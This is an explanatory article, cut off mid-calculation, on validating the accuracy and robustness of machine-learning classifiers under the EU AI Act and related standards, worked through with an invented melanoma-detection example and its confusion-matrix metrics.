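# Validating the accuracy and robustness of machine-learning systems: metrics, independent test data and the gap between clean and perturbed accuracy

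## Accuracy, robustness and validation explained

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises skin cancer, developers collect thousands of photographs, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Validation means gathering evidence that such a system performs well enough for its intended purpose. A model can contain millions of numbers, and reading them is little help in predicting its output for the next photograph, so this evidence has to come mainly from testing the system on cases with known answers and counting the errors.

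Most of that evidence concerns accuracy, which is roughly whether the system's outputs are correct, and robustness, which is whether they stay correct when conditions get worse. Both words have more than one meaning, and much confusion about validation comes from switching between them.

The example here is an invented classifier (a system that sorts inputs into classes) that receives photographs of skin lesions and flags those a specialist should examine for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its figures are also invented.

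### Training, tuning and test data

A label is the answer recorded as correct for a case. Labels are also called "ground truth", a term that overstates their reliability. In their joint vocabulary of AI terms, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2022) note that the term does not imply that labels match reality. The label for a skin lesion, for example, may come from a laboratory report on removed tissue or only from a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph, which is weaker evidence.

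Developers split their labelled cases into three sets. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, to fit the training set. Developers use the tuning set to make choices that the algorithm leaves open, such as how large the model should be, when to stop training, or how high a suspicion score must be before the system flags a lesion. They use the test set only to measure how well the finished model performs.

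A program that stored every training photograph with its label and looked up the answers would score 100% on the training data but couldn't label a new patient's photograph. Tuning data have a milder version of the same problem. A team that trains fifty models and keeps the one with the best tuning score has partly selected for luck, so that score will tend to overstate the model's results on fresh cases. The chosen model therefore needs to be tested on a third set, the test data, which by ISO/IEC's definition share no items with the other two sets.

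The term "validation data" can be misleading, because machine-learning papers often use it for the data on which a model is tuned. So does the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, reserve "testing data" for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market. A good score on the Act's "validation data" is weak evidence for validation proper, because developers used that data to tune the system.

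### Counting right and wrong answers

The test set for the invented classifier holds 2,000 lesions from 2,000 patients. Of these, 100 are melanomas and 1,900 are benign. Each lesion is either a melanoma or not, and the system either flags it or does not, which leaves four possible outcomes. A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 90 | 10 | 100 |
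| Benign | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 280 | 1,720 | 2,000 |

The 90 melanomas that the system catches are true positives, and the 10 that it misses are false negatives. The 190 benign lesions that it wrongly flags are false positives, and the 1,710 that it clears are true negatives. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all cases = (90 + 1,710) / 2,000 = 90%

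The system also happens to classify 90% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and 90% of the benign lesions (its specificity) correctly.

A program that labels every lesion benign would miss all 100 melanomas but be right about all 1,900 benign lesions. Its accuracy would be 95%, five percentage points higher than the classifier's.

When a condition is rare, a rule that always answers "no" has high accuracy, because its accuracy is one minus the prevalence, the share of positive cases. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, compares two tests for a cancer that 1% of people have. One test always answers "no cancer" and errs in 1% of cases. The other finds every cancer but raises a false alarm for 2% of the healthy, so it errs in 1.98% of cases (2% of the 99% who are healthy) and has the lower accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026),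 in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy" for melanoma. They point out that a program answering "no melanoma" to everyone in the general population could score about as high. Accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a needless referral the same weight, although no doctor would consider them equally serious.

### The two senses of accuracy

None of this makes accuracy a bad word to put in a law, provided that the law means something else by it. The AI Act demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" from systems that it classes as high-risk. What the word means there is clearest from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks the European standards bodies to draft the technical detail. Accuracy in that document is the "capability of the AI system to perform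 the task" that its makers designed it for. The Commission adds a warning against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct predictions, which is only one possible metric among several. (A metric is a rule that turns predictions and labels into a score.)

In early 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected that the proposed Act was wrong to rely on accuracy metrics. It gave the example of cancer diagnosis, where a system could have a high accuracy score but still miss the disease often enough to cause deaths. The ICCL later said that the Commission's request had dealt with the problem.

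"Accuracy in the broad sense" refers here to the capability, and plain "accuracy" to the share of correct predictions. The Act's term "performance", defined as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, is close to the broad sense, as is "functional correctness", the term standards writers use. A plain accuracy of 90% can be calculated from the confusion matrix, but no formula gives a capability, so somebody has to argue for it from scores and facts about the task. The answer also depends on the purpose. A classifier that misses one melanoma in ten might be useful as a second opinion for a dermatologist but dangerous as a phone app that tells people they don't need to see a doctor.

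The same example shows the difference between verification and validation. In a draft specification, ISO/IEC (2025) treat verification as comparing the system with its written specifications, and validation as comparing it with the explicit and implied needs of users and organisations. Suppose the written specification for the lesion classifier requires only that it reach at least 90% accuracy on the test set. An engineer can verify that the classifier meets this requirement and that the one-line program easily exceeds it. Validation is needed to find the problem because the fault is in the specification itself.

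### Robustness

A test on ordinary photographs doesn't show how a system handles a blurred one, an unfamiliar camera or a hair across the mole. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), a quality standard for AI systems, defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". The circumstances it lists include unseen, biased and invalid inputs, external interference, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker has crafted to cause an error. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the draft of a second edition on which voting closed in March 2026, keeps the definition word for word.

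Robustness means maintaining performance, so it is relative to a starting level. A one-line program that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, because no blur or attack can change its output. Robustness is therefore worth having only in a system that is already good at its task. For this reason, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, start any robustness test with a trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is known.

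The larger difficulty is that "any circumstances" makes the claim universal, while a test covers a finite list of cases. A single failure would disprove the claim, but passing any number of tests cannot prove it. A colour photograph of only 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^150,528 different forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of those are meaningless noise, but even the plausible photographs of skin are too many to test. The circumstances cannot be listed in full either. ISO/IEC (2025) concede in 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, that the inputs are hard to explore exhaustively and that no complete list of ways to specify the circumstances is possible. No system can work in every circumstance anyway, because some photographs, such as one taken with the lens cap on, contain no information about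 the lesion.

Formal methods use mathematical proof and can sometimes show that no change below a stated size will alter the output for a particular photograph. ISO/IEC describe these methods as suited to conditions that vary locally, and statistical tests as a way to explore a wider range of conditions without a guarantee. A formal proof of this type shows only that the output stays the same, not that it was correct, since there is no formula for melanoma to check the output against.

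The definition describes robustness as a "degree", so nobody has to show that a system is perfect. But comparing two systems requires deciding which circumstances count, and how much. Without that decision, a system that copes with blur but fails in poor light cannot be ranked against one that copes with poor light but fails on blur.

Tamponi and colleagues reach a more usable definition of robustness by refining the vague idea that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output. This idea leaves open which changes and which outputs matter. A more specific version is that performance under certain disturbances should stay close to performance without them, but it still leaves open which disturbances, which aspect of performance, and how close. Answering these questions requires choosing what has to stay stable (robustness "of what") and what may vary (robustness "to what").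 Tamponi and colleagues build on the philosophical account of Freiesleben and Grote, which treats robustness as a relation that also includes a tolerance and a domain.

In its simplest form the relational definition reads: performance X stays within tolerance T under changes P. For a metric on which higher is better, and a test set D, that means

X(D) − X(p(D)) ≤ T for every change p in P

where X(D) is the score on the unaltered cases and X(p(D)) the score on the same cases after the change. For the lesion classifier, X might be the share of melanomas that it catches, P might be blur up to a stated strength, and T the loss that a clinic could accept. With accuracy as X, the left-hand side is the gap between clean and perturbed accuracy.

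This claim is much narrower than the one in standard 25059. Its main advantage is that a test can settle it, at least for a finite list of changes and the cases in D. The draft 24029-3 takes a similar approach. Testers must set the tolerated drop before they begin, and the system counts as robust in that respect if the measured drop is smaller. The drawback is that "robust" no longer means anything without the three terms that go with it. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of deliberate attacks on the input, which matter a great deal for a self-driving car but may not matter at all to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

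### From a test score to a claim about use

Validation uses a system's results on test cases, whose labels are already known, to predict how well it will perform on new ones. If a classifier was right about 1,800 of 2,000 test lesions and caught 90 of 100 melanomas, we infer that it will do about as well on future patients. This inference requires that the metric measures what matters, the test data are independent of development, the sample is large enough, and the tested conditions cover the conditions of use.

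The one-line program shows how much the choice of metric matters, because it easily satisfies the other three premises. It learned from no data, so nothing could leak from the test set into its development. It would score about 95% in any clinic with the same share of melanomas, whatever the camera. Its test score is therefore an excellent predictor of its future scores, even though the score itself is of no interest. The premise about the metric also covers labels, because a metric compares predictions with labels and any labelling errors distort the score.

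Test data can be in separate files from the training data and still not be independent of it. If the training data contains one photograph of a mole and the test set contains another photograph of the same mole, the second is hardly a new case. The draft 24029-3 asks developers to keep the content of the test set independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical. The invented test set has only one lesion per patient, which rules out repeats within the set, but some of those patients could still appear in the training data.

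The claim about missed cancers rests on only the 100 melanomas among the 2,000 cases. Each melanoma changes the share caught by one percentage point, and a different 100 melanoma patients might well have produced seven misses, or fourteen.

The AI Act includes the specific context and conditions of use in a system's "intended purpose". Suppose hospital photographers took the test pictures with a special lens, while the eventual users will hold a phone over the patient's arm in poor light. The score is then valid for hospital photographs but does not establish how accurate the system will be on the users' pictures. Robustness tests can use altered inputs to extend the tested conditions towards those the system will meet.

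A strong premise does not make up for a weak one. For example, testing on a million photographs from the wrong camera gives a very precise estimate of accuracy for that camera, not for the one the system will use. When a premise fails, the score is poor evidence that the system is good, but this does not show that the system is bad.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that research evaluations mostly compare models with one another, while the Act calls for a judgement about a system in its application. Comparing models is easier, and much machine-learning practice developed around it. A flawed test can often still rank models correctly, since every model faces the same flaws, but those flaws can make a claim about what will happen to patients wrong.

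## Why laws and standards require appropriate accuracy without a number

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, but specifies no figure, metric or list of disturbances to test. It mostly leaves the company that makes a system to judge whether the system is fit for use, but regulates how the company chooses, measures and reports its own figures.

### The duties in the AI Act

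Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe two ways a system can count as high-risk. Its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as education, law enforcement and public services. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that has to pass an outside assessment under existing EU product-safety law. The lesion classifier would probably be high-risk because it is a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market.

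The central provision is Article 15. It requires systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use. A hospital that buys the lesion classifier should therefore be able to read what share of melanomas it detects, if its maker chose that metric. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues take this as an acknowledgement that such methods are still lacking, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks.

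For robustness, Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Read literally, this is stricter than "appropriate", and the article does not explain how to reconcile the two. It suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. The lesion classifier could, for example, refuse to judge a badly blurred photograph and ask for another. This would not improve the model's reading of blurred photographs, but it would reduce the harm they cause. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial inputs, although ISO/IEC 25059 counts them under robustness. A provider that tests robustness by the ISO definition therefore gathers evidence for two legal duties.

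Article 9(8), on risk management, requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The natural reading of a probabilistic threshold is a limit on a rate, such as the share of melanomas that the system misses, since no test can promise the right answer for an individual patient. The makers of the lesion classifier would have to write down which rates matter, and the limit for each, before they saw the test results.

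Article 10 also requires the data, including the test set, to be relevant to the intended purpose, to be sufficiently representative, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. A provider selling a phone app would struggle to meet these conditions with hospital photographs alone.

All of this goes into the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV specifies. The provider must list its accuracy metrics and explain why they are appropriate for the system. It must also give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. For the lesion classifier, that could mean separate figures for light and dark skin. So the Act requires accuracy figures, but the provider chooses the metrics and the minimum values.

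These duties don't yet bind anyone. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems under the product laws in Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page. The later date would apply to the lesion classifier. The recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement partly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

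### How harmonised standards should fill the gap

The open wording follows a pattern in EU product law. Legislators set "essential requirements", which specify a result to achieve or a risk to address, and leave the technical means to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues draw two conditions for the wording from the Commission's guide to product rules. It must be precise enough for standards bodies to write specifications from it, and it must let providers and authorities judge compliance when no standard exists.

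The process starts when the European Commission formally asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, for a standard. Their experts draft a text, and the Commission reviews it. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. From then on, a provider that follows this harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

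The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, so full compliance with a standard on logging creates no presumption about accuracy. Under the request, every standard must include an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and states which relevant requirements it leaves out.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may show by other means that its system is accurate enough, but it must then make the whole case itself. Most providers will assess their own systems, outside bodies will assess certain others, and national authorities will monitor compliance once systems are on the market.

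In its June 2025 request, the European Commission came closer to asking for numbers than the Act does. It asked for specifications that require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their metrics and levels, in view of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For certain systems, it also asked for metrics that measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels" "where justified". A minimum detection rate in a standard for dermatology software would fit that wording.

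The instructions on robustness are much shorter than those on accuracy. The standards must cover every element of Article 15(4), the paragraph on resilience, but the Commission does not say how. Some general conditions apply to both accuracy and robustness. Where applicable, standards must contain objectively verifiable criteria and methods for testing them. Because drafters cannot consider every intended purpose, they must at least offer a range of technical options for manufacturers to choose from. They must also take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research.

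### Where the standards stand in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of 31 August 2025. That October they took what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the bodies aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported strong opposition from specialists involved in the work, some of whom thought that suspending the usual search for consensus broke the bodies' own rules.

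The draft European standard prEN 18229-2, the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework", originally covered both accuracy and robustness. It reached a round of comments that closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the Serbian standards institute ISS's record of the project. But by July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, gave the subject of Part 2 as transparency. Its list of major standards in preparation included no general part on accuracy or robustness.

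Accuracy and robustness returned on 4 August 2026 as separate projects. DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Neither entry shows a draft. The renumbering has caused some confusion. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract is about transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote a non-binding robustness guide for providers to use until the standards arrive, and it refers them to prEN 18229-2 under the old title.

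One standard for the Act has completed the process. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard supporting the Act. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, not how well a system performs. Parts 4 and 5 are still at the project stage, so no provider can yet gain a presumption of conformity for accuracy or robustness by following a standard.

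These two parts cannot meet the target of late 2026. The part on logging, which is further along, went to CEN-CENELEC members for formal comment in May 2026, and the draft on transparency is dated January 2027. Parts 4 and 5 may still arrive before the duties start to apply, but with little time to spare. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027. In October 2026 the Commission proposed faster procedures for European standards in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a plan to cut the average time from six years to four and to clarify when "common specifications" can be used as a back-up if standards are not ready.

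International standards from ISO and IEC cover some of the same topics, but they do not create a presumption of conformity on their own. CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on those international standards only where they are compatible with the Act.

| Standard | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | 2022 specification covers classification only; broader standard in development |
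| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Assessing the robustness of neural networks | Parts 1 and 2 published; Part 3, on statistical methods, known as a draft |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Defining quality characteristics of AI systems, including robustness | 2023 edition published; second edition in development |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Testing AI systems | Series in development |

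The makers of the lesion classifier might get more help from prEN 18281, a European draft on evaluating computer vision systems, which Portail Qualité also lists as in development.

NIST, the US government's measurement agency, does not set a universal score either. It develops metrics and test methods for performance and robustness in areas such as language, vision and robotics, and its framework for managing AI risks lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework is voluntary, whereas a provider in the EU will have to satisfy Article 15 whether or not a standard exists.

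### The case for leaving the number out

If the Act had required 90% accuracy from every high-risk system, the one-line program that calls every lesion benign would pass by a wider margin than the lesion classifier. If the law instead required systems to catch 90% of positive cases, a program that flagged every lesion would comply. Setting a minimum for both benign and malignant cases would exclude both programs, but legislators would then have to find a pair of numbers that suited both exam marking and medical diagnosis.

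No such pair exists, because the costs of errors differ too much. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should reject many harmless videos rather than let one harmful video through. A shop may accept many false alarms if the system catches most thieves, though the people it wrongly stops might disagree. Even the same system can need different levels of performance in different jobs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner notices something suspicious. An AI system that replaced the dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform them, but one that supported the general practitioners could be useful at a lower level of performance.

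The highest achievable accuracy also differs between tasks. A system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school cannot be nearly as accurate as one that reads printed forms, because much of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet. A minimum accuracy strict enough to be useful for form readers would ban every dropout predictor. Banning them might be the right policy, but a threshold set for form readers would be an odd way to decide that.

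Article 8 of the Act ties the requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so what counts as appropriate can rise as accepted practice improves. If legislators had instead written a figure into the Act in 2024, based on what good systems could do then, it would be too lenient for the systems of 2028, and they would have to amend the Act to raise it.

The case against setting a number is even stronger for robustness, because a single number would also require a single list of disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six types of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on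 American ones. Both teams compared the same metric before and after the change, but we can't infer from either result how that network would have done in the other test, so a legal limit of, say, a five-point drop would have meant something different for each.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across the Act's range of uses. Their argument succeeds against a single threshold for every use, but it is much weaker against a threshold for one narrow task, where the errors, their consequences and the available alternatives are roughly the same across providers. The Commission's request allows for such thresholds, so the remaining question is why providers should have so little guidance in the meantime.

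### The objections

Article 15 does poorly on the Commission's second condition, that authorities should be able to judge compliance without a standard. Tamponi and colleagues object that its robustness provisions set general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. They say this style of law has worked for lifts and machinery but is harder to apply to statistical systems whose evaluation depends on value judgements. An inspector who thinks the lesion classifier misses too many melanomas cannot cite a figure from the Act or, for now, a standard.

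The choices can also be arbitrary. The duty to define thresholds in advance stops a provider from lowering a threshold after a bad test, but not from setting it low to begin with. The provider has already seen the system's scores on its tuning data when it sets the threshold, so it knows roughly how the system will do. Suppose two providers have identical classifiers, each likely to catch about 90 melanomas in 100. The more cautious provider sets its minimum just above that figure and fails its own test, while the other passes because it set its minimum just below.

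Both research teams also fear superficial compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect that providers may rely on research-style comparisons between models and give little thought to the harm that errors cause. Outside auditors, with limited access and resources, would find this hard to detect. A file could contain a metric, a justification for it, a threshold and a passing score even if nobody had considered how many missed cancers would be acceptable.

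This risk is real, but a fixed number would not remove it. The maker of the one-line program could meet the number without having to explain anything to anyone. When a justification is on file, an authority can at least challenge it if it is poor. The procedural approach therefore depends heavily on whether authorities have the expertise to read these files critically, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that expertise still has to be built.

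Standards will probably not settle the hardest choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies tend to avoid difficult value questions, and the researchers expect the accuracy standard to concentrate on procedure and leave those questions to providers and eventually to enforcement agencies. If the drafters did fix a number, critics would instead object that a private committee had decided how many missed melanomas the public must accept.

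A non-governmental organisation made a complaint of this kind to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the Commission was doing too little to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable, given that private institutions write them. The Ombudsman asked the Commission what criteria it would use to review the standards and whether it had the expertise in-house. The decision of 25 November 2026, in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman urged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open about their procedures, and made suggestions for doing so.

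The texts are also hard to obtain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, says that ongoing projects are confidential. Drafts released for public comment are for sale, and DIN charges from €90.50 for the one on logging. A medical device maker can easily afford that, but it is harder for patient groups and academics, who would need several standards and face copyright limits on sharing copies. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often work with other definitions of robustness because they cannot freely read the official one. In March 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission's request acknowledges that people may ask for the AI standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. This helps people who want to read a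 finished standard more than those who hope to influence a draft.

### Standards for particular domains

Tamponi and colleagues propose to narrow the choices by arranging standards in layers. Horizontal standards, which apply to every sector, would set out common principles and terms. Domain-specific standards would then identify the risks in a field such as healthcare and catalogue the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, which they could update faster than a standard. Providers could share their experience and propose new methods, but their contributions would have no official force. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where companies test systems under the supervision of national authorities.

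A dermatology standard of this type could require every provider to test for blur, poor light, unfamiliar cameras and hair across the lesion. Two providers could set different thresholds, but a buyer could still compare their results. The proposal also addresses the Commission's demand for a range of options with guidance on choosing among them, a demand that Tamponi and colleagues doubt general standards can meet.

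The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wants the horizontal requirements to be prescriptive enough to guide the choice of tests for a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They are probably right about robustness, since the tests for two networks that both read medical images were so different.

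The main weakness of the layered plan is the labour it needs. CEN and CENELEC have yet to publish a separate draft on accuracy for all sectors, and a set of standards for each domain would need many more experts. The repository would ease the delay, but its advice would not carry the presumption of conformity that makes a harmonised standard attractive. Providers who contribute methods would also have an incentive to favour tests that their own systems pass.

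More detail would not necessarily settle what level of harm is acceptable, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that task-specific standards will give explicit guidance on this. The current drafts are also some way from the layered plan. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, which carries the abstract of Part 4, describes requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector". The draft on computer vision is narrower, but it covers a type of technology, so it would apply to both the lesion classifier and a camera that counts cars.

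## When the choice of a metric is justified

The makers of the lesion classifier could truthfully report 90% accuracy, 32.1% precision or an F1 score of 47.4%. All three figures come from the same errors on the same 2,000 lesions. The AI Act requires the makers to document their metrics and explain why they are appropriate, but it does not specify what a good explanation contains.

A choice of metric counts as justified here if a written explanation links the system's intended purpose to the harms it could do, the errors that would cause those harms, a metric that counts those errors, and the metric's known failures. The lesion classifier is meant to pick out lesions that a specialist should examine. The most serious harm is an untreated melanoma, which a false negative can cause, and sensitivity counts false negatives. The known failure of sensitivity is that a program that flags every lesion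 scores 100%, so the makers also need a metric for the harms of false positives, such as needless biopsies and longer waits for other patients.

When a provider documents why it chose a metric, an outsider can find the weakest step in the reasoning. In its guide to accuracy, AESIA (2025) tells providers to derive metrics from the intended purpose and the risks they have identified, and to document their reasons. Its worked example is a system that sorts complaints into true and false. The identified risk is that the system misjudges a true complaint and the complainant doesn't get proper help. One of the metrics the provider in the example selects is AUROC, which measures how well a system's scores rank cases. But a system can rank complaints well and still reject many true ones if its cut-off is in the wrong place. The metric that matches the stated risk is the share of true complaints the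 system rejects, and adding it would strengthen the example.

### What the common metrics count

In the formulas below, TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The formulas for sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 follow the ISO/IEC technical specification TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022).

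| Metric | Formula | Lesion classifier | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% | Perfect for a program that flags everything |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1,710 / 1,900 = 90% | Perfect for a program that flags nothing |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 280 = 32.1% | Ignores missed cases and depends on prevalence |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 380 = 47.4% | Ignores true negatives and hides which error is common |
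| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 90% | Contains a hidden weight that depends on prevalence |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is pulled toward the lower of the two. With precision of 32.1% and sensitivity of 90%, F1 is about 47%, while the ordinary average would be 61.1%. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the classifier could correctly identify another million benign lesions without changing its F1.

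The program that calls every lesion benign has a sensitivity of 0%, a specificity of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the failure is visible in its balanced accuracy, though it was not in its plain accuracy. Its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) because it never labels a lesion malignant. Software that replaces this with 0% or 100% without warning would report a meaningless number. The draft European standard prEN 18281, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), requires implementers to guard against such cases.

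### The same classifier where melanoma is rarer

In the test set, 5% of the lesions are melanomas. That might be realistic for a specialist clinic, but a phone app for the general public would see far fewer. Writing π for prevalence,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

At a prevalence of 0.5%, precision would be 0.0045 / 0.104, or about 4.3%. Among 20,000 lesions, 100 would be melanomas. The classifier would still catch 90 of them, but it would also flag 1,990 of the 19,900 benign lesions. That is about 22 false alarms for every melanoma found, compared with about two in the test set. F1 would fall from 47.4% to 8.3%. Accuracy would stay at 90%, but only because this classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

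The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over to the new population. They may not, because melanomas in people who have not yet seen a doctor could be smaller and harder to recognise. Still, a precision figure means little without the prevalence at which it was measured. When a condition is rare, developers often add extra positive cases to the test set, which makes the estimate of sensitivity less uncertain but inflates precision. They should then recalculate precision for the prevalence expected in use.

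### Ranking and calibration

The classifier gives each lesion a suspicion score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more melanomas and raise more false alarms. The metrics in the table describe one threshold, whereas AUROC covers all of them. Its full name is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area has a simpler meaning:

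AUROC = the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one

A tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The lesion classifier's confusion matrix gives only a range for its AUROC. There are 190,000 ways to pair one of the 100 melanomas with one of the 1,900 benign lesions. In 81% of these pairs, the classifier flagged the melanoma and cleared the benign lesion, so the melanoma must have the higher score. In 1%, it did the opposite. The remaining 18% could be in either order, so the AUROC is between 0.81 and 0.99.

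AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but the probabilities would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

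Calibration is the property that goes missing in this example. A model is well calibrated if, among the lesions to which it gives a 10% probability of melanoma, about one in ten is a melanoma. One common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

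ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. The result depends on the number of bins, so CEN-CENELEC require users of the metric to report how many bins they used.

A model can have a perfect ECE without being able to tell melanoma from benign lesions. If the one-line program attached a confidence of 95% to each of its "benign" verdicts, it would be right 95% of the time on the test set, so its ECE would be zero. ECE therefore needs to be combined with a measure of how well the model tells cases apart. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for melanoma, 0 for benign), reflects both calibration and this ability. But when a condition is rare, even a model that can't tell cases apart can score well. A program that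 gave every lesion a 5% probability of melanoma would score 0.0475, not far from the perfect score of 0.

Calibration matters most when people see or use the model's probabilities, for example when a hospital sets its own threshold. If users see only "flagged" or "not flagged", the error rates at the fixed threshold are more informative.

### What a missed melanoma costs

Sensitivity and specificity leave open whether the classifier does more good than harm. One way to find out is to count a missed melanoma as equal to r false alarms and add up the errors on the test set:

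- the classifier misses 10 melanomas and raises 190 false alarms, at a cost of 10r + 190
- calling everything benign misses 100 melanomas, at a cost of 100r
- referring everyone raises 1,900 false alarms, at a cost of 1,900

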